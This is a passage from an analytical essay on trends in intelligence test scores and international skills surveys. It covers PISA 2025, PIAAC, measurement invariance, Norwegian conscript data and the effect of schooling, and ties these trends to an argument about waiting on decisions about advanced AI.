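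### Poorer countries and the world average

Most of the good data come from Europe, although most of the world's children grow up in Asia and Africa. The limited evidence suggests that gains have lasted longer in poorer countries. Winter and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found an average rise of 0.22 points a year, with the clearest gains in middle-income countries. They also cite research suggesting that scores are rising in less developed countries and falling in richer ones, narrowing the gap between them.

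Yaqiang Qi and Yajie Xiong compared ten groups of Chinese adults born between 1935 and 1984. Later-born groups scored higher in vocabulary and mathematics, according to a summary titled *Flynn effect was proven again in an intercohort rise of cognitive ability*. Both skills depend heavily on schooling. The youngest participants are now over 40, so the study cannot show whether scores are still rising among young adults in China.

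Researchers have recorded strong gains in Kenya and weaker ones in Brazil, but Hegelund and colleagues cite a review that found falling scores in 13 countries, some of them in Africa and South America. South Asia, with about a quarter of the world's people, is perhaps the largest gap in the evidence. A local study of schoolchildren cannot show how scores are changing across a country of more than a billion people.

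Population growth gives fast-growing countries more weight in a world average, which increases the effect of both their current scores and their trend. Suppose that a quarter of the world's young adults live in rich countries and average 100 on some test, while the rest average 90 because they have had less schooling. The world average is 92.5. Over the next decade, the rich countries lose 1 point, the others gain 2, and the rich countries' share of young adults falls to a fifth. The new average is 93.4, compared with about 93.8 if the shares had stayed the same.

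In this example, the world average rises while scores fall in every rich country. If the poorer countries gained less or the population shifted faster, the world average could fall even though most people live where scores are rising. The real figures are uncertain because comparing score levels between countries requires a test that works the same way in all of them, and such tests are rare.

The best current estimates are:

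| Group | Period | Yearly change in IQ points | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish men aged about 19 | born 1980–2000 | about −0.1, partly from the change to computers | Strong |
| Norwegian conscripts | born after 1975 | falling | Strong |
| Finnish conscripts | 1997–2009 | −0.2 | Fairly strong, but old |
| German 15-year-olds, figural reasoning | 2012–2022 | −0.5 | Fairly strong, for one skill |
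| Europeans over 50, simple mental tasks | 2005–2022 | +0.1 to +0.4 | Fairly strong, but not a test of reasoning |
| American online volunteers | 2006–2018 | −0.2 overall, +0.45 for rotation | Weak |
| Americans taking the WAIS-5 | 2008–2023 | +0.1 | Weak |
| Chinese adults, vocabulary and mathematics | born 1935–1984 | rising | Moderate, but silent on the young |
| Africa, South Asia, Latin America | recent decades | probably rising in many countries | Weak |

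These figures do not support a single world trend, because they cover different skills, ages and periods, and the regions with the most young people have the least data. A world average might also be the wrong figure for the trend argument, since a few countries, especially the United States and China, will make most of the important decisions about advanced AI. The direction of the trend is uncertain in the United States, and the gains in China are clear only for people born before 1985.

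## What school and adult skills surveys show

School and adult skills surveys cover more countries than recent intelligence tests, and they measure skills closer to the reasoning people use at work and in public life. They do not show a general rise either. Reading and mathematics scores among 15-year-olds have fallen in most rich countries since 2015. Adults' scores have changed less, rising in some countries and falling in others.

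### What PISA and PIAAC measure

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs both main surveys. PISA has tested 15-year-olds every three or four years since 2000. PIAAC, also called the Survey of Adult Skills, tests people aged 16 to 65 in literacy, numeracy and problem solving. An interviewer asks about their background, then supervises while they answer the test questions, which they have done on a tablet since 2023.

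Both surveys test whether people can use what they know. The OECD's *What is PISA?* defines reading proficiency to include understanding, evaluating and reflecting on texts. According to *PISA 2025* (Schleicher, 2026), students at the top two levels in science can criticise methods and evidence and justify decisions in unfamiliar situations. Anyone judging a claim that an AI system is safe would need similar skills.

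PISA and PIAAC are not intelligence tests. Scores depend heavily on schooling and on how well people know the language of the test. Students who do well in one PISA subject tend to do well in the others, as people do on different mental tests. Within countries, the correlation is 0.80 between reading and mathematics and 0.88 between science and mathematics. But average scores in different subjects don't always move together. Between 2022 and 2025, reading fell sharply and science barely changed.

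The designers repeat some earlier questions so they can compare one round with another. A statistical model assigns each question a difficulty, so if students in 2025 do worse on the repeated questions than students did in 2022, the estimate of average ability goes down. The designers can place new questions on the same scale because the same group of students answers both old and new ones.

The trend a skills survey measures depends partly on which questions it repeats from earlier rounds. A question about a printed timetable could become harder for people who have only ever used an app, even if they read as well as people did before. The OECD's *How adults’ proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed* therefore adds a "linking error" to the usual margin of error when it compares rounds of PIAAC.

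Changes in format can also distort comparisons over time. PISA moved from paper to computers in 2015 and changed its statistical model in the same round, so comparisons that start in 2015 are safer than those that start earlier. The definition of reading has been more stable recently. The 2025 test kept the reading framework introduced in 2018, according to the Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025*.

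### PISA scores from 2015 to 2025

The OECD published the latest PISA results in September 2026. More than 760,000 students took the test in 91 countries and economies, representing about 33 million 15-year-olds. The table combines average changes from the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* and the OECD's summary of the results:

| Subject | OECD, 2022–2025 | OECD, 2015–2025 | The ten-year change in SDs | In years of schooling | Outside the OECD, 2015–2025 |
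|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | −14 | −28 | −0.28 | −1.4 | −16 |
| Mathematics | −9 | −22 | −0.22 | −1.1 | −8 |
| Science | no clear change | −7 | −0.07 | −0.4 | no clear change |

One standard deviation (SD) is about 100 PISA points. In science, students at the 90th percentile score 258 points higher than students at the 10th, a gap of about 2.6 SDs on a bell curve.

Reading scores recently fell by 0.28 SDs in ten years, which is a large drop. IQ scores rose somewhat more slowly in the twentieth century, by about 0.2 SDs a decade. Reading scores can fall because students have read less or missed lessons, even if they solve unfamiliar problems as well as before, so the drop doesn't show that teenagers have lost 4 IQ points (0.28 × 15).

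German PISA scores can be roughly compared with the fall of 0.38 SDs in students' figural reasoning between 2012 and 2022. Between 2015 and 2025, the PISA scores fell at a rate of about 0.44 SDs a decade in reading, 0.45 in mathematics and 0.24 in science. The periods differ, and the similar figures do not prove a common cause, but they make it harder to dismiss either decline as a quirk of one test.

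Years of schooling are easier to picture than standard deviations but less exact. The OECD estimates that students gain about 20 points a year at around age 15. Its newest estimates come from places where the testing date had moved, so that students took the test at different ages. The yearly gain in reading was 34 points in Scotland, 12 in the United States and 11 in Serbia. American students scored 14 points lower in reading in 2025 than in 2022, which is more than a year's progress at the American rate but less than half a year's at the Scottish rate. The OECD advises against using a single figure to convert every difference.

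### Why the pandemic cannot explain the whole fall

Thomas reported for Reuters that average reading scores peaked at 501 in 2012 and had fallen to 466 by 2025 (*Teen reading slumps to worst this century due to surge in screen time*, 2026). Science scores peaked in 2009, so both declines began years before the pandemic.

But most of the fall in reading is more recent. The OECD's *Foreword* to the results reports a fall of 25 points between 2018 and 2025, which leaves only about 10 points for 2012 to 2018. The move to computers makes those 10 points less certain. Mathematics scores stayed close to their 2003 level until 2018, then fell by 15 points by 2022 and another 9 by 2025, so a large pandemic effect is more plausible in mathematics.

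School closures do not explain the pattern between countries. Sweden kept its schools open between February and June 2020, and its reading scores fell 21 points between 2022 and 2025. Costa Rica closed its schools for about 20 weeks in that period, and its scores did not change significantly. The 14-point fall in reading after 2022, the largest between any two rounds of PISA, came after schools had reopened.

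The pandemic could still have done damage that took time to appear. Students who took the 2025 test were 10 or 11 when the pandemic began, an age when children move on from basic literacy to harder texts, and absence from school remained high in many countries afterwards. The OECD suspects that screens and a decline in reading for pleasure have also hurt performance. In OECD countries, 46% of students now use AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn, according to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*. Because PISA tests different students each time, its results cannot be used to separate the effects of these changes.

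### Which students lost most

Between 2022 and 2025, the gap between students from advantaged and disadvantaged families narrowed, mainly because advantaged students did worse. Reading scores fell by 20 points among advantaged students and by 4 among disadvantaged ones. In mathematics, advantaged students lost 14 points, while disadvantaged students' scores did not change significantly.

The gap between strong and weak performers widened at the same time, by 3 points in reading and 8 in mathematics. This can happen without a wider gap between rich and poor students. Family background accounts for only about 12% of the differences in science scores within countries, so many weak students come from well-off homes.

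The strongest students, who are the most likely to become researchers and officials, declined less. Across the OECD, the share of students reaching the top two levels fell by 2 percentage points in both reading and mathematics from 2015 to 2025 and did not change in science. The share below the basic level grew by 10 points in reading and 9 in mathematics. Unlike the Danish conscript scores, which bunched together, PISA scores have spread out, mostly because the weakest students have fallen further behind.

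The United States partly avoided the general decline. Its science and mathematics scores were about the same in 2025 as in 2022, and its share of top performers in science grew over the decade. The American sample did not fully meet PISA's standards, so these results are less reliable than most.

### Where scores rose

Eight countries and economies improved in all three subjects between 2022 and 2025. Jordan, for example, gained 32 points in science, 20 in reading and 26 in mathematics. The United Kingdom gained 12 points in science and held steady in the other two, which was unusual for a rich country.

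Türkiye has one of the best records over a longer period. Between 2015 and 2025, its scores rose 62 points a decade in science, 34 in reading and 35 in mathematics, and it ended the period with fewer weak students and more top performers. Cambodia, the Philippines and Qatar also improved in every subject. Most of these countries started with low scores, so they may be catching up by adopting methods that richer school systems already use. But Chinese Taipei was already among the top performers and still trended upward in all three subjects.

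Averages can understate progress in poorer countries. PISA includes only 15-year-olds who are in school and have reached at least seventh grade. When a country keeps more of its poorest children in school, weaker students enter the sample and pull the average down. The OECD also tracks the score that the top quarter of all 15-year-olds reach, including those not in school. In Paraguay, average reading scores fell at a rate of 23 points a decade, but this threshold held steady in reading and rose in mathematics and science. Some of the fall outside the OECD may therefore reflect wider access to school.

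The survey also misses much of the world. No country in South Asia took part in 2025. China's results come from Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang, which had the highest science and mathematics scores in the survey. The OECD doesn't report how their scores have changed since 2022, and four rich areas would be weak evidence about the whole country anyway. PISA therefore leaves the trend among young people in China almost as uncertain as the intelligence tests do.

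### Adults since 2012

Twenty-seven countries and economies took part in both rounds of PIAAC. The second took place in 2022 and 2023, 11 years after the first in most of them and 6 to 8 years after it in the rest. The number of countries that rose or fell was as follows:

| Change | Literacy | Numeracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | 2: Finland (+15) and Denmark (+9) | 8, including Finland (+17), Singapore (+17) and Estonia (+9) |
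| No significant change | 14 | 12 |
| Fell | 11, including Poland (−31), Lithuania (−28), Korea (−23) and New Zealand (−21) | 7, including Lithuania (−22) and Poland (−21) |

One standard deviation on this scale is about 50 points, so Finland's gain in literacy was about 0.3 standard deviations and Poland's loss was about 0.6. Literacy also fell in the United States.

By 2023, many countries also had more older people and more immigrants, and both groups tend to score lower. When the OECD reweighted the 2023 results to match the earlier round's mix of ages, sexes and immigrant backgrounds, Austria's fall in literacy shrank from 11.9 points to 5.6 and France's from 6.7 to 5.0. Literacy in Norway and Sweden would have risen rather than stayed flat, and the falls in numeracy in Korea and the United States would no longer have been statistically significant. In most countries, though, the adjustment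 made a modest difference.

The adjusted figures help explain the trend, but the unadjusted ones matter more for the argument about waiting, because a country has to make decisions with the adults it has. If ageing lowers the average, the fact that it would have risen in a younger population is not a reason to wait.

The share of adults with a degree or similar qualification grew in almost every country. Based on past patterns, changes in education alone should have raised average literacy by more than 6 points in England, the Netherlands and Singapore, but it did not rise significantly in any of them. Among adults with these qualifications, scores fell in 13 countries and rose only in Finland.

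This does not prove that universities have become worse. Suppose the strongest people who would once have stopped after school now go to university, where they are weaker than the average student. Their move lowers the average skill of both graduates and non-graduates, even though nobody has become less skilled. Still, a forecast is likely to be too optimistic if it assumes that each extra graduate will be as skilled as earlier graduates.

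Adult literacy has also changed little over three decades, even though education expanded. Of the 17 countries and economies that the OECD can compare with a survey from the 1990s, only Finland improved overall, by 15 points. Average scores in PIAAC were within 20 points of those in the earlier survey everywhere except Poland and Sweden.

Among people aged 55 to 65, numeracy rose in eight countries, but literacy rose in only four and fell in 12. Spain was one of the eight, and older people's arithmetic there also improved strongly in the European survey of ageing. Older Europeans' gains in recalling words and naming animals therefore do not extend reliably to understanding and evaluating what they read.

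PISA and PIAAC can also show opposite trends. Literacy rose among Finns and Norwegians aged 16 to 24 between the two rounds of PIAAC, while PISA reading scores fell steeply in both countries. The groups overlap only partly, because people aged 16 to 24 in 2023 turned 15 between about 2014 and 2022. Teenagers may also catch up later. The OECD compared students who took PISA in 2009 with adults born in the same years, and found higher literacy at around age 30 than at 15 in Finland, Norway and many other countries. This comparison is approximate because the two tests use different scales, but it suggests that a fall at age 15 need not lead to an equal fall among adults.

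### Whether people now try less hard

PISA results do not affect students' grades, so students have little reason to do their best. If they now try less hard than earlier students did, scores could fall without any loss of skill. Avvisati, Buchholz and colleagues note in *Item characteristics and test-taker disengagement in PISA* that disengagement is particularly likely when little depends on the result.

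Some evidence supports this explanation. In most countries, students said they had put less effort into PISA in 2025 than students did in 2018 or 2022. More students also rushed. In the part of the reading test that asks students to judge simple sentences quickly, the share who gave fast, wrong answers rose from almost 7% in 2018 to 11% in 2025. Another OECD figure for 2025 is 9%, which would still be a large increase.

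As a rough estimate, if an extra 5% of students rushed and each scored 100 points lower as a result, the average would fall by 5 points, a fifth of the 25-point fall in reading since 2018. 100 points is a high estimate of the loss, but students who don't count as hasty may also have tried less hard.

Other evidence suggests that a general loss of effort is not the main cause. PISA randomly assigns some students to take reading in the first hour and others in the second. The second group scores more than 10 points lower on average, presumably because students get tired. If students had become less able or willing to keep going, this gap should have widened. The OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles* found that the gap had not widened, and that scores often fell more among students who took reading first.

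The researchers also looked for students who gave the same answer to every item in a list that included contradictory statements, such as feeling lonely at school and making friends easily there. Such careless answering was slightly less common in 2025 than in 2018 or 2022. The most extreme form of it increased most in Latvia, where reading fell by 45 points in three years, but still reached only 2.2% of students there.

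The stable science scores are further evidence that students had not stopped caring about PISA, since that should have lowered their scores in every subject. A reluctance to work through long texts fits the results better, because text length was a strong factor in the decline in reading. This reluctance would be a real loss for society if people also avoided long texts when something important depended on them, but PISA cannot show whether they do.

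Effort is a more serious problem in PIAAC, at least in a few countries. The OECD's *Reader's guide* reports that in Israel, Lithuania, New Zealand, Poland, the Slovak Republic and Spain, people who seemed to make little effort often had the same few interviewers. Some of the interviewers in Poland had broken the survey's rules, for instance by completing an implausible number of interviews in one day.

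In *Did Illiteracy Double in Poland?*, Sitek and Chyl-Tanaś (2026) found that very rapid responses to the Polish literacy questions rose from 0.4% to 6.2% between the two rounds. Unanswered questions rose from 5.6% to 14.2%, while wrong answers fell slightly, from 32.5% to 31.4%. The drop in correct answers therefore came from the rise in unanswered questions. People may have left questions blank because they found them too hard, and Sitek and Chyl-Tanaś do not claim that the decline is an illusion. They could not determine how much of it came from low effort or from the interviewers.

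Of the four countries with the largest falls in literacy, all but Korea are on the OECD's list of countries with interviewer problems. The OECD adjusted its analysis to limit the effect of these problems, but the large falls in Poland, Lithuania and New Zealand are still weak evidence that adults' skills are collapsing. However, literacy also fell in countries without these problems, such as Austria and the United States.

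## Whether the scores measure reasoning ability

Even when people try as hard as earlier generations did, their scores can change for reasons other than ability. Words in an old test go out of use, schools stop teaching a method of calculation, or children play games with a type of puzzle long before they see it in a test. Researchers can detect some of these changes by checking for measurement invariance, which means that people of equal ability have the same expected score whatever their generation. Sets of different tests have usually failed this check, though some single tests have passed. Scores are therefore better evidence of changes in particular skills than of a change in reasoning as a whole.

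### How scores can rise when ability does not

The check starts from a simple model of a test score:

score on test j = intercept j + loading j × ability + error

Nobody can observe ability directly, so researchers infer it from how scores on different tests correlate. In this example, ability is measured in standard deviations, with the average person at 0. The intercept is the expected score for a person of average ability. The loading is the number of marks added to the expected score by each extra standard deviation of ability. The error covers luck and any skill that matters only on that test.

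Suppose two generations take the same three tests, on patterns, words and arithmetic. In the first generation, every test has an intercept of 20, a loading of 4 and errors with a standard deviation of 3. The second generation has the same average ability but grew up with pattern puzzles, so its intercept on the pattern test is 24.

| Test | First generation | Second generation, more used to patterns | Second generation, if ability had risen instead |
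|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 20 | 24 | 21.3 |
| Words | 20 | 20 | 21.3 |
| Arithmetic | 20 | 20 | 21.3 |
| Total | 60 | 64 | 64 |

The total has a standard deviation of about 13 marks, so 4 extra marks look like a gain of 4.6 IQ points. Anyone who saw only the totals would report a Flynn effect, even though nobody's ability had changed. A real rise in ability of a third of a standard deviation would produce the same total, but scores would rise on all three tests. If the loadings differed, scores would rise more on the tests with higher loadings.

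Researchers fit the model to both generations at once and add restrictions in order, first requiring the same tests to reflect the same abilities in both generations, then equal loadings, equal intercepts and finally equal amounts of error. A restriction that makes the model fit much worse is probably false. Comparisons of averages depend on equal intercepts, because without them two people of equal ability can have different expected scores just because they were born at different times.

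A failed check does not prove that ability stayed the same. Suppose that pattern scores rose by 4 marks, word scores rose by 2 and arithmetic scores did not change. If the arithmetic test is the fair one, ability has not changed and the other two tests have become easier. If the pattern test is the fair one, ability has risen by one standard deviation and the other two tests have become harder for people of the same ability, perhaps because the words are dated and people rely on calculators. Both explanations fit the average scores equally well, so researchers need other evidence to decide which test is fair.

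A test can also pass the check and still give misleading scores. The check compares the parts of a test with each other, so it can't detect anything that affects all the parts in the same way, as a move from paper to computer might.

When researchers compare the questions within a single test, a pass supports a claim about one skill, such as completing patterns. A claim about general ability needs evidence that scores on different tests rose or fell together, as in the last column of the table.

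### Five older datasets and the Norwegian conscripts

In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (2004), Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues checked five sets of results. Three were Dutch: an adult Wechsler test from 1967 to 1999, an aptitude test from 1984 to 1995 and a children's intelligence test from 1982 to 1993. The other two were published results from Estonia and Denmark, which they reanalysed.

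Wicherts and colleagues concluded that measurement invariance between generations was untenable. On some subtests, people in one generation scored higher than people of equal ability in the other, as in the invented pattern test. The score gains therefore cannot come entirely from gains in the abilities that the tests aim to measure. But the bias appeared in only some subtests, so those abilities may also have improved.

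The Norwegian conscript records allow a similar check on nearly every young man from 1957 to 2008, all of whom took the same three tests. In *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree used a model in which the test year can affect scores on each test both directly and through general ability. A direct effect means that scores on a test rose or fell by more than general ability can explain.

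The average score rose until 1993, mainly because men got better at figure matrices. Matrix scores then held steady while word and maths scores fell. In 2008, the last year studied, men did worse at maths than men had in 1957. The blogger Cremieux adds in *The Demise of the Flynn Effect* that the model fitted unacceptably badly whenever the researchers required equal intercepts, and that the links between the tests and general ability had also shifted.

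Nordmo and colleagues conclude that neither the rise nor the fall reflects a change in general ability, but the failed check alone can't establish that. With only three tests, the result depends heavily on which one is fair, and the researchers' own explanations give reason to doubt two of them. According to a summary of *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, they think word scores fell because the vocabulary had become outdated, and maths scores fell because schools had moved away from calculation by hand. If those tests were already becoming harder before 1993, a real gain in general ability could have gone undetected. It is safer to conclude that the total score can't be used to compare the intelligence of Norwegians across these decades.

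Comparing brothers does not remove this problem. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2018) uses the same conscript scores, for men born between 1962 and 1991. It finds the trend within families, so the trend cannot come entirely from changes in which families have children. But if a word has gone out of use, a younger brother will find it harder than his older brother did, even if they are equally able.

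In France, scores reportedly fell by 3.8 points. Andrzejewski and colleagues note that a later analysis of the same data found that ability had not declined and that the scores differed because some questions had worked differently in the two groups.

### Higher scores and weaker correlations in Austria

Andrzejewski and colleagues, researchers in Austria, found gains that remain after the check, at least within single tests. They studied 1,392 people aged 14 to 85 who took the same six-part test in about 2005, 2011 or 2018. In four parts, people continued number series, solved arithmetic problems, rotated cubes in their minds, and memorised the brand, price and origin of 15 products. The other two parts tested verbal skills.

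Scores rose on every part between 2005 and 2018, by about 3 IQ points in verbal comprehension and 14 in number series. The questions within each part worked the same way in 2011 and 2018, so people probably became better at these tasks. The evidence for the earlier gains is weaker, because the researchers did not have the answers to individual questions from 2005 and that year's sample did not match the population in age and sex.

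The gains were very uneven, and people's results on the different parts became slightly less correlated. A single factor accounted for 90.8% of the variation in scores in 2005 and 89.2% in 2018, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The phrase "decreasing *g*" in the paper's title refers to this weaker correlation, not to a fall in the average Austrian's general ability.

*Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns may be due to a decreasing positive manifold* (2024), a University of Vienna study, provides stronger evidence. The "positive manifold" is the set of positive correlations between subtests that the general factor summarises. In representative samples of Austrians tested up to 19 years apart, scores rose on every subtest while these correlations weakened by up to 7%, a statistically significant fall.

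Oberleiter, Wurzer and colleagues (2025) suspect that people are becoming more specialised. In *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence*, they compare this to a decathlete who concentrates on one event, such as the javelin. The athlete's total score rises at first, but further training brings smaller and smaller gains. Eventually the losses in the neglected events outweigh those gains and the total falls. If whole generations specialise in a similar way, average test scores could rise, level off and then decline.

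Their own results did not support this idea. They examined test scores from 204 Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers recruited between 1992 and 2016. Scores rose on all 12 subtests between 1992 and 2007, but the correlations between subtests showed no consistent change.

This is weak evidence against specialisation, because the sample is small and everyone in it had passed a demanding selection process. Scores on arithmetic word problems rose by 2.4 points a year, or about 36 points in 15 years. A rise this fast probably reflects chance or changes in who applied and got in more than any change in Austrians generally. Oberleiter and colleagues also point out that very able people may have had more specialised abilities to begin with.

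The weaker correlations in the general population may mostly reflect weaker performers catching up, a simpler explanation than specialisation. The 2024 study also found that Austrians' scores had become less spread out, with weaker performers gaining more than stronger ones. A narrower spread of ability weakens correlations between tests even if nobody specialises. In the invented example above, ability accounts for 64% of the variation in each test. If the standard deviation of ability shrank by 10%, that share would fall to 59%, a relative drop of about 8%.

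Whatever the cause, weaker correlations make it riskier to generalise from one skill to another. It is also risky to generalise from the gains among older Europeans, which do not seem to reflect a rise in general intelligence, according to SHARE-ERIC's *Europe's older adults are getting smarter each generation*. Being able to name more animals in a minute, for example, does not necessarily make a generation better at weighing evidence.

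### Whether the gains are specific to the tests

Cremieux argues that the intelligence of the population has barely changed beyond what shifts in its makeup would predict, and that the Flynn effect and its reversal mostly disappear once researchers correct for changes in the tests. If people had simply become more intelligent, Cremieux reasons, scores on every test should have risen, with the largest gains on the tests most closely related to general ability. Several researchers have found the smallest gains on those tests, although others have found no such pattern.

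This would answer Flynn's question about cricket. Victorians were familiar with the game, so they could have understood its rules perfectly well and still done badly on unfamiliar pattern puzzles.

But some evidence does not fit the strongest version of this view. The recent Austrian gains passed the check within each subtest, so they are hard to explain by a few questions becoming easier. Wicherts and colleagues also found no such bias in some of the subtests they examined.

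The term "test-specific" can also mislead, because in the factor model it covers everything that a test does not share with the other tests in the set. Norway's conscripts took only one pattern test. If young men had become better at many kinds of abstract reasoning, much of the improvement could still have looked specific to that test, because vocabulary and calculation depend less on abstract reasoning. Familiarity with the test's format could have produced the same result. To tell these two explanations apart, researchers would need several different tests of abstract reasoning, preferably including some that looked nothing like puzzles.

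On a more moderate reading, many gains are real but narrow. This explains why Austrians improved much more at number series than at verbal comprehension. It also fits the much smaller improvements outside intelligence tests. American school results did not rise nearly as much as IQ scores, and adult literacy has changed little in most countries since the 1990s. Reading and schoolwork should have improved more if general reasoning had risen as much as IQ scores.

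### Flynn's "scientific spectacles"

Flynn thought that people had gained something broader than skill at puzzles. According to Science Norway, he was clear that genes alone could not explain such a large change, and he looked for causes in people's surroundings. His main idea was that modern people see the world through "scientific spectacles", meaning that they habitually sort things into abstract categories and reason about situations they have never encountered.

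Flynn gave the example of a test question that asks what dogs and rabbits have in common. A child in 1900 might have said that people use dogs to hunt rabbits. The answer that earns full marks is that both are mammals, though the child's answer is also true and more useful on a farm. Flynn's account fits the uneven gains among American children, who improved far more at saying what two things have in common than at vocabulary or arithmetic.

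Flynn also drew on interviews by the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria, who visited villages in Uzbekistan in the early 1930s. Luria told villagers that all bears in the far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there are. Some people who had never been to school replied that they could speak only of what they had seen, and that he should ask someone who had been there. People with even a little schooling were much more likely to conclude that the bears there are white.

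In another task, Luria showed villagers a hammer, a saw, a hatchet and a log and asked which three belonged together. Many refused to leave out the log, because the tools would be useless without wood. They could see how the objects worked together but had little interest in grouping them under the word "tool".

The interviews make it more plausible that capable adults can do badly on abstract problems. They are weaker evidence about richer countries in the past, since rural Uzbekistan in the 1930s was very different from the United States or Britain in 1900. Some of the villagers may also have been wary of strangers asking odd questions at a time when the Soviet state was forcing farmers into collectives.

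Flynn looked for signs of the same change in ordinary life. In a 2013 TED talk, he said that older school exams in Ohio asked 14-year-olds for facts, such as state capitals, while later exams asked for explanations, such as why a state's largest city is often not its capital. He also said that about 3% of Americans had intellectually demanding professions in 1900, compared with about 35% at the time of the talk.

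Flynn thought the habit had also improved moral arguments. He recalled asking his father, who was born in the nineteenth century and had some racial prejudices, how he would feel if he woke up black. His father thought the question was stupid because nobody had ever woken up black. People who won't consider such a possibility are hard to persuade with an argument that depends on it.

These examples suggest a real change in how people think, but they do not show how large it is. Exams show what schools wanted from students, and more people may hold demanding jobs because the economy created more of them. Flynn worried that young people knew too little history to judge politics well, so he did not think better abstract reasoning was enough.

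His account is compatible with failed invariance checks. If people became better at classifying things and thinking hypothetically, scores would rise most on the tests that reward those habits. The intercepts on those tests would shift, and the general factor might not rise at all. A researcher could then correctly report that general intelligence had not increased, even though people had become better at an important kind of thinking. Hypothetical thinking would be useful in decisions about advanced AI, because judging whether a system is safe requires thinking about what it might do in situations that have not yet arisen.

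### Applying the same standard to falling scores

The best-supported decline is the fall of about 5 points in German students' figural reasoning. Oberleiter and colleagues required loadings, thresholds (the equivalent of intercepts for right-or-wrong questions) and error to be equal over time. The model's fit index dropped only from 0.968 to 0.964, well within the usual limit of 0.01. If a few questions had gone out of date, it would probably have dropped more.

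In earlier research, results on this test correlated at more than 0.90 with another test's estimate of fluid ability, and at 0.65 to 0.69 with scores in listening, spelling, reading and writing. But these correlations come from comparing students with one another, and a skill can decline across a whole generation without related skills declining as much. For example, Oberleiter and colleagues suggest that teenagers may spend less time reading maps, solving puzzles and drawing. That could make them worse at figure puzzles without much affecting how well they judge an argument.

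The switch from paper to computer also leaves some doubt about the size of the fall. But we can reasonably conclude that German 15-year-olds became worse at working out sequences of figures. We would need evidence from other reasoning tests to conclude that their general reasoning fell by the same amount.

Norway's decline is weaker evidence that reasoning has worsened. Young men have lost very little if they no longer know words that were common in the 1950s. Being worse at calculating by hand would be a real loss, though perhaps of a skill they seldom need. Their matrix scores held steady, which counts against a general decline in the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Danish conscripts still answer questions from the 1950s too, so changes in their scores could have similar causes.

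To show that reasoning ability has risen or fallen, critics of modern education and optimists both need to establish that the test stayed fair while scores changed, and then that the change extended beyond the skill the test measures. Critics sometimes dismiss the twentieth-century gains as practice at puzzles but treat the recent losses as proof that people are becoming less intelligent. Optimists can make the opposite mistake by blaming every decline on outdated tests.

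In the formula for the gain from waiting, v is the share of a change in scores that reflects real ability, and it varies across the evidence. It may be close to 1 for recent Austrian gains in number series, if the formula counts only that skill, and it is zero for the apparent decline in France. For general reasoning, v is probably well below 1 for both the twentieth-century rise in scores and Norway's recent losses. Flynn's account leaves room for a large improvement in abstract thinking. But if most people in rich countries already think abstractly, another decade would add much less than a decade did when the habit was new.

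## What raised scores and what has lowered them

Changes in people's surroundings caused most of the rise in test scores and probably most of the recent falls. Schooling has the best-supported effect, roughly 1 to 5 IQ points per extra year, and iodine made a large difference where diets lacked it. Researchers know much less about why scores have fallen.

### Brothers born in different years

A country's average score can change because children in every kind of family start to score differently, or because the mix of families changes. Suppose half of a country's boys come from families whose sons average 104 and half from families whose sons average 96, so the overall average is 100. If migration or larger families raise the second group's share to 60%, the average falls to 99.2. This change in mix doesn't make younger brothers score lower than their older brothers, so a decline between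 brothers must have another cause.

Comparing full brothers also tests genetic explanations. Each brother inherits a random half of each parent's genes, so a boy born in 1985 is no more likely to inherit genes that lower his score than his brother born in 1980.

Bratsberg and Rogeberg applied this reasoning to Norwegian conscripts born between 1962 and 1991. Average scores among first-born sons rose until the 1975 birth year and then fell just as clearly. Press reports put the fall at about 7 points a generation, or a little over 0.2 points a year.

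Their simplest comparison of brothers also showed a rise, a turn around 1975 and a fall, but the fall was much smaller than the one between families. Migration or fertility might have explained the difference. Bratsberg and Rogeberg therefore looked more closely at families whose first two children were both boys, and made three adjustments:

- The brother of a very high scorer usually scores above average but lower than he does, simply because he is unlikely to be as lucky.
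- The gap between first-born and second-born sons can itself change over time, for instance if more later-born children start to finish high school.
- In the later years more men had no score, and these men tended to have low-scoring brothers, so the raw averages hid part of the fall.

After these adjustments, the trend between brothers fully matched the trend between families. The exact match depends on the adjustments, but brothers' unadjusted scores also rose and fell. Bratsberg and Rogeberg also checked fertility directly and found that low-scoring men had fewer children than other men.

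The cause must therefore have changed over time and affected brothers differently. There are still many possibilities, including words in the test going out of use, and Bratsberg and Rogeberg did not try to choose between them.

Norway may not be typical. Wänström, O'Keefe and colleagues (2023), in *It Runs in the Family*, describe earlier research on an American survey in which most of the trend lay between families. They analyzed about 9,200 children of about 4,000 mothers in the same survey and found higher mathematics and reading scores in families whose first child was born later. But all the mothers were born between 1957 and 1964, so the mothers in those families were also older when they had their first child. Older first-time mothers tend to have more education and money, which could produce this result without any change between generations, so the Norwegian data are a much better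 test.

### Schooling

People who spend longer in school score higher on intelligence tests, partly because high scorers choose to stay longer. To isolate the effect of schooling, researchers need differences in schooling that ability did not cause.

Norway created such differences between 1955 and 1972, when it raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine. Municipalities made the change in different years. Brinch and Galloway, in *Schooling in adolescence raises IQ scores*, compared the change in scores in municipalities that had just adopted the reform with the change over the same period elsewhere. They used the results of 107,223 men born between 1950 and 1958, whom the draft board tested at about 19.

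The reform raised average IQ by 0.6 points. It raised average schooling by only 0.16 years, presumably because most boys already stayed beyond the seventh year. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 3.7 points for each extra year, with a margin of error of almost 2 points either way. A simple comparison of men with more and less schooling gives a higher figure, 5.1 points per year, as expected if abler boys stay in school longer.

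Brinch and Galloway also tested false reform dates, two years before and two years after the real one. Neither showed a significant effect, so it is unlikely that the reforming municipalities were improving faster anyway. However, the reform also standardised what schools taught, so part of the 3.7 points may come from better lessons rather than extra time.

Scores rose by about 1.6 points across these birth years, so the reform accounts for more than a third of the rise. Researchers can rarely trace so much of the Flynn effect to one policy.

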